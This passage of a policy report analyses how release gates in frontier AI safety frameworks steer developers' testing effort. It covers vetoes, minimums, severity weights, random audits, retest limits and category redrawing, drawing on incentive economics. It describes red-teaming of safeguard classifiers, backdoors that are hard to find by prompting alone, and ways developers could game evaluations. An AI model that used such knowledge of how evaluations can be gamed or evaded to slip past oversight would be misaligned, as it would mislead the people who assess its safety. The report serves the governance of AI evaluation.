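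These scores describe written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse. The assessment also came before Anthropic's 2026 revision. The finding still matters for predicting where effort will go, because a company that can decide after testing what "severe" means may be able to move the threshold, which is much easier than repairing the model.

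Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Separate thresholds may encourage this neglect, because a trial in a listed category can affect a release decision, while open-ended exploration usually can't until someone adds a new category. A developer that wanted only to satisfy its framework would therefore put little or nothing into exploration.

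California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and many companies write only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so it is hard to fine them for not taking those steps.

### What companies disclose about effort

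No major developer is known to publish a full account of how it divides its evaluation budget among hazards, or how much elicitation effort each one gets. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result in one category means that the model is safe or that the test was too small to find a problem.

A few published details suggest where effort goes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to at least match the combined findings of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared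 the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

This shows that Anthropic invested substantially in one hazard it considers especially grave, as an all-pass or severity-based rule would encourage. It doesn't show what share of the company's effort the work took or how much went to other hazards. The company also judged its own success, and finding as many flaws as the bounty hunters did is not evidence that few remain.

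Anthropic estimated in its October 2024 policy that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. If failing a capability test may oblige a company to assign that many staff to protections, the failure could cost far more than the test itself, which increases the temptation to test lightly.

Outside evaluators can learn more than the public, but the amount varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure about a company's internal tests. At the lowest level, the company makes brief statements, such as a yes-or-no assurance about its results. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest includes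 full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

An assurance like that is better than nothing, but it isn't enough to judge how the company divided its effort. At the lowest level, an evaluator might not know whether the company had run 50 trials on cyberattacks or 5,000. The evaluator would then struggle to decide whether to use its limited time repeating the company's tests or examining a category the company had neglected.

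### Time for outside evaluators

Companies give outside evaluators anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had a week or less.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can use existing benchmarks and basic red-teaming, but usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that went wrong. With 20 days they can do more of this, but the company may have to delay the release, and it may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the released version.

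A short evaluation period can force an evaluator to skip some hazards, even if the company's release rule requires every category to pass. Suppose a team must test for five hazards and needs three working days to prepare each test. In five working days, it can prepare one test and spend two days running it. In 20, it can prepare all five and spend five days running them.

An evaluator with one week will therefore probably choose a hazard it already has a test for. That makes good use of the week, but may leave the newest or hardest hazards without any outside check. Several evaluators could each take a different hazard if the company gave them all access at the same time and they knew who was covering what.

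Deeper access to the model can partly compensate for a shortage of time. With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read responses, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With somewhat more access, they can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues explain that this reduces the variance of some measurements, so evaluators need fewer samples for the same precision. If they can also fine-tune the model, they may bring out abilities that prompting alone would miss.

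Evaluators need time to use additional access, and some problems are very hard to find without that access. Extra weeks of prompting may not uncover a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. A company that gives evaluators access to a model's internals must also guard against leaks, although Charnock and colleagues think technical controls, legal agreements and supervised work on the company's premises could probably limit the risk.

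Access can also determine which hazards an outside evaluator is able to test properly. To measure what a model could do without its safeguards, an evaluator needs a version without safety training and with any separate filters turned off. A company that supplied such a version for cyber tests but not for biological ones would steer the outside budget toward cybersecurity, whatever its release gate required.

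## Changing the gate: vetoes, minimum testing, weights and category boundaries

A rule-maker may want to forgive an occasional failed test without encouraging developers to neglect the hazards whose tests are hardest to pass. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them.

### Rewarding one task among several

In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. If the tasks compete for the same attention, a higher rate for one draws effort away from the others. Schools, for example, can test basic skills more easily than creative thinking. If a teacher doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for results in basic skills is

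*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the effort on thinking that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If both kinds of effort are equally valuable and a unit of one displaces half a unit of the other, the rate should be half the value of the result. If it displaces a whole unit, the rate should be zero.

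Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

Release is a large reward that a regulator can't replace with a fixed wage. The regulator can, however, change which results qualify for release by making a neglected category count for more or competing categories count for less. It can also impose constraints, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess.

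Their model uses pay that rises steadily with results, while a gate is all or nothing. MacDonald and Marx (2001) come closer to a gate in *Adverse Specialization*. They study activities that compete for the worker's effort but that the employer needs together, and find that large rewards should come only from success on several at once. Hazard categories are like these activities, because good safeguards against cyberattacks are worth much less if the AI model will help with a biological weapon.

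### Veto categories

A veto category blocks release if it fails, even if all the others pass. Suppose the developer in the A to E example still needs three passes out of five, but D has to be one of them. D has a 50% chance of passing, and there is a 95% chance that at least two of the other four pass, so the release probability is 0.50 × 0.95, or 48%. The table gives the pivotal probabilities with a veto on D and with a veto on E.

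| | A | B | C | D | E | Release probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority gate | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 77% |
| With a veto on D | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.95** | 0.03 | 48% |
| With a veto on E | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.97** | 19% |

With either veto, a step of effort helps most in the veto category on all three response curves. However, a veto on D makes work on E even less worthwhile than before, because once D has passed, A, B and C will almost always supply the other two passes. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this displacement. If the rule-maker gives a veto to the hazard that is easiest to measure, a more serious hazard may get less attention than it would under a simple majority.

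A veto also protects only against the hazard it covers. In the earlier example, the majority gate released a model with two dangerous categories 87% of the time. A veto on one of those categories reduces this rate to 5%, but a veto on a safe category leaves it at 87%.

The main objection to vetoes is that nothing can offset a false alarm in a veto category. This is a much smaller problem if the developer can satisfy the veto with safeguards instead of a harmless capability result. If adequate safeguards for E are available 90% of the time, a majority gate with a veto on E allows release 89% of the time, compared with 95% without the veto. Someone must also have the authority to enforce a veto, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave it unclear who does.

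### Category minimums

A category minimum requires some testing in every hazard category, even those the developer expects to fail. A minimum of 100 trials each for D and E would add 200 trials to the 897 clean trials needed to certify A, B and C at a 1% failure rate. This would put results for D and E on record, although 100 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate just under 3%.

A minimum can also change where the developer puts the rest of its effort. In the earlier example, E needed five units of preparation out of a budget of ten, and under the majority gate the developer did better by spending all ten on C and D. If a minimum forces it to spend five units on the preparation, it does best to put the other five into E as well. The advantage is small, since the release probability is 85.4%, compared with 84.7% if the other five go to C and D.

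A useful minimum must cover elicitation as well as the number of trials, because the developer has an incentive to test lightly and may otherwise meet the minimum with weak trials. If each attempt to elicit a failure succeeds 1% of the time, 100 trials of one attempt each have a 37% chance of finding no failures. With ten attempts per trial, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

METR's template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, suggests what such a requirement could look like. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a developer has to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make, including fine-tuning, good prompts and useful tools. The template requires this effort only for models that reach at least one of several thresholds on cheap benchmarks or have had special training on biological or chemical data. This saves money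 on weak models, but the approach works only if the benchmarks are sensitive enough.

The main objection to minimum testing requirements is that they measure the amount of testing rather than what it finds. They also need to grow with the budget, or they become trivial to meet, as China's minimum numbers of test questions can.

### Scoring a red team by its lowest count

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to make a red team spread its own effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests, records how long each member takes to get useful answers past the safeguards, and then estimates how much misuse those delays would deter.

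The red team can attempt the requests in any order, so it can start with the easiest, but a real attacker needs help with each stage of the work. Clymer and colleagues therefore consider grouping the requests by stage and scoring the team by the lowest number it fulfills in any group. A team that fulfills 12, 9 and 2 requests in three groups would score 2, and it could raise its score only by fulfilling more requests in the third group.

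The proposal is an optional variation that they have not tested, and it concerns stages of one route to harm. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the lowest count across stages is a reasonable measure of progress. It would be a bad measure across separate hazards. A red team that extracted 20 dangerous answers about biological weapons and none about cyberattacks would score zero, and could raise its score only by working where the model was hardest to break. A rule-maker could use the lowest count to check that a red team had covered every hazard, but not to decide on release.

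Clymer and colleagues also discuss why a red team might not try hard. Its members may work for the developer, own shares in it or get bored. The researchers propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, giving them no shares, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. People in a public bounty program would earn money only for requests they fulfill. A bonus for each success would still draw effort to the easiest requests, which is a good reason to combine it with a rule about balance.

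### Weights by severity

A majority gate can give more weight to serious hazards. Suppose E counts as two passes and the others as one, so release requires four of six points. In the A to E example, the release probability falls to 40% and E's pivotal probability rises to 0.71, the highest of the five. E becomes the best category for extra effort on all three response curves.

But a model that fails E can still be released if it passes A, B, C and D. E fails in 51% of releases under this rule, compared with 75% under the simple majority. Giving E, the gravest hazard, a third point while still requiring four hardly changes the release probability, but it weakens the requirement on the other categories, because the developer can then release the model after it passes E and any one of them.

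Weights can also help under a pooled score. Model Y had failure rates of 6% on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but passed with an unweighted average of 4.2%. If biological weapons have 60% of the weight and the other four categories have 10% each, its score rises to 5.1% and the gate blocks it, although a slightly better result on manipulation would let it through.

The main objection to weighting categories by severity is that there is no agreed scale for it, and companies would probably lobby for weights that suited their models. A veto is easier to explain because the rule-maker only has to decide which harms are unacceptable.

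### An independent evaluator

A rule-maker could also take control of some of the budget away from the developer. The best evidence for doing so comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 233 randomly selected plants out of 473. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had independent engineers recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

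Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but rechecks found that 59% did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so choosing better auditors doesn't explain the result. The dirtiest plants also reduced their pollution.

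The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Auditors also had standard instruments for measuring particulates, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure help with a biological weapon.

In the A to E example, an independent evaluator would have no reason to favor A, B and C, and would probably run many trials on D, whose result is the least certain. But the developer would still decide what to repair, and could keep neglecting E if the majority gate stayed the same. An independent budget therefore improves the measurements more than it improves the model, unless the gate also changes.

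In their work on job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second. For the same reason, a developer could also give the search for unlisted hazards to a separate team with a fixed budget and no targets for passing tests.

### Announced tests and random audits

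Requiring passes in three categories named in advance removes the need for a statistical correction, but where the developer directs its effort depends on who names them. A developer would choose A, B and C, which would give it a 51% chance of release and no reason to work on D or E. If a regulator chose C, D and E, the developer's chance of release would be 6%.

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, shows that whether a regulator should keep its choice secret depends on how much it can check. For example, if there are enough police, drivers who don't know where the patrols are will obey the speed limit everywhere. If there are too few, drivers will risk speeding on every road, and announcing the patrols at least protects the roads that have them.

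Suppose a developer saves $1 million by neglecting a category and loses $4 million if an audit exposes the neglect. If the regulator audits two of five categories at random without announcing which, neglecting any one has an expected cost of $1.6 million, so the developer neglects none. With only one such audit, the expected cost falls to $0.8 million, and the developer neglects all five. The regulator can do better by announcing that the single audit will fall on C, D or E. Neglecting any of those then has an expected cost of $1.33 million, so the developer neglects only A and B. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one highway.

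An audit can also be part of the gate. Suppose the developer needs three passes out of five, and an auditor then picks one of the five categories at random, tests it if the developer skipped it, and blocks release if it fails. In the A to E example, the release probability is 55%. Every category now has a similar chance of deciding the outcome, with pivotal probabilities from 0.29 for E to 0.35 for C, and the auditor tests at most one more category.

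The main objection is that two equally dangerous models could get different decisions because the auditor randomly drew different categories. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a similar trade-off in pay. When an employer decides at random which of two tasks to reward more, risk-averse workers balance their effort between the tasks but bear more risk. The paper finds that a predictable scheme is better if workers don't mind risk much, or if the employer doesn't especially need balanced effort.

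Audits may improve behavior beyond the categories they examine. Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco found in *The Effect of External Examiners in Italian Schools* that an external examiner lowered test scores in both monitored and unmonitored classes at the same school, presumably by discouraging cheating. A developer's hazard teams might likewise be more careful if they knew an auditor was on site, though there is no known test of this.

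### Retesting after a failure

A developer that can repeat failed tests has another way to pass without improving the model. Suppose a category has a 5% failure threshold and each test has 200 trials. The table shows how often the category passes if its true failure rate is 4% (safe) or 6% (unsafe).

| Rule after a failed test | Safe category passes | Unsafe category passes |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 82% | 34% |
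| One retest, counting all 400 trials | 92% | 40% |
| One retest, counting only the new trials | 97% | 57% |

With two retests that count only the new trials, the unsafe category passes 71% of the time. This rule also encourages the developer to spend its budget on retesting D after a narrow failure, which may cost less than repairing E. Counting all the trials lets a category recover from an unlucky result without discarding the earlier results.

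US drug manufacturers face a similar limit. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, a court rejected repeating tests until a product passes, and the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) covers what manufacturers should do after a failed test. They can't average a failing result with passing ones to get an acceptable figure. For a hazard category, adding up the trials is defensible only if they all measure the same failure rate and the developer chose the plan in advance.

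The main objection to strict limits is that tests sometimes break. If investigators find that faulty scoring caused a failure, the developer should be able to discard the result and start again. Someone independent of the developer should confirm the fault, because a developer will look much harder for faults in a failed test than in a passed one.

### Where one category ends and another begins

All of these rules depend on a list of categories, so a developer that can edit the list can change the result. Suppose a model fails on biological weapons and cyberattacks but passes on manipulation and autonomous action. A majority gate blocks the model because it passes only two of four categories. If the developer splits manipulation into political persuasion and fraud, and the model passes both, it passes three of five and can be released. Merging the two failed categories into one also allows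 release, because the model then passes two of three.

Splitting categories also has a large effect on effort. Suppose a developer splits A and B into two categories each, and each pair always gives the same result. Release then takes four passes out of seven, and A and B can supply all four. The release probability rises from 77% to 91%, and the probability that E is pivotal falls from 0.24 to 0.07.

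Redrawing category boundaries can change the result under other gates too. Under an equally weighted pooled score, splitting Model X's chemical weapons category into five, each with a 2% failure rate, lowers the model's average failure rate from 7.0% to 4.8%, below the threshold. Splitting doesn't help under an all-pass gate, but merging can. If Model X's 6% failure rate on cyberattacks and 2% rate on chemical weapons are merged into a single 4% rate, the combined category passes and hides the cyberattack failure.

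Ederer and colleagues list exploiting classification rules as one of the main ways to game an incentive scheme. They describe law schools that cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores used in a national ranking. No AI developer is known to have redrawn its hazard categories to pass a gate, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

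Fixing the list of categories before testing prevents the simplest ways to game the rule. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. It also requires the developer to publish the change with a record of earlier versions. A permanent list would be too rigid because new hazards appear. A rule-maker could let a failure in a new category block a release immediately, but not count a pass in that category toward the required number until the next model.

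A broad category also leaves the developer free to choose mild examples of the hazard. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate work. If a red team can't get those past the safeguards, it probably can't get the others in the category past them either. The developer would need evidence for that assumption, but could then cover a broad hazard with fewer tests.

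### The case for a majority gate

A majority gate is most attractive when tests are noisy and false alarms have serious consequences, because an all-pass gate would then often block safe models. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A majority gate also makes sense if the categories overlap so much that their tests all measure one hazard.

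The table below compares a majority of repeated tests on one hazard with a majority across five hazards. The threshold is 5%, and each test has 200 trials unless the table lists a different number. The safe model has a true failure rate of 4% on every hazard. The unsafe model has a rate of 6% on one hazard, the one tested in the first two rows, and 4% on the others.

| Tests and rule | Trials | Safe model released | Unsafe model released |
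|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard, majority of five tests | 1,000 | 96% | 22% |
| One hazard, all trials added up | 1,000 | 95% | 10% |
| Five hazards, majority must pass | 1,000 | 96% | 89% |
| Five hazards, all must pass | 1,000 | 37% | 15% |
| Five hazards, all must pass, one retest counting all trials | about 1,200 | 66% | 29% |
| Five hazards, all must pass, 1,000 trials each | 5,000 | 78% | 8% |

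Both majority rules release the safe model 96% of the time. Requiring a majority of repeated tests to pass also blocks most unsafe models, because each test gives evidence about the same failure rate. But if the majority is taken across hazards, a model that is unsafe on one hazard can still be released because it passes on the other four.

Even for a single hazard, requiring a model to pass a majority of five tests is less accurate than combining their trials into one count, if every test works properly. The majority rule has an advantage if one test is faulty. Suppose a scoring error makes a safe model appear to fail 20% of the trials in one test. The model still passes under the majority rule 85% of the time, but almost always fails on the combined count. A majority rule therefore makes most sense for several different tests of the same hazard, any one of which might be faulty.

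In the last two rows, the gate allows for noise within each hazard but still requires all five to pass. A single retest lets many safe models pass that would otherwise fail and adds only about 200 trials, but it also nearly doubles the chance of releasing the unsafe model. Using 1,000 trials for each hazard reduces both errors but takes five times the budget. A developer that can't run that many trials has to trade off delaying safe models against releasing unsafe ones. The majority rule across hazards is a poor way to do this, because it releases the unsafe model three times as often as the all-pass gate with a retest.
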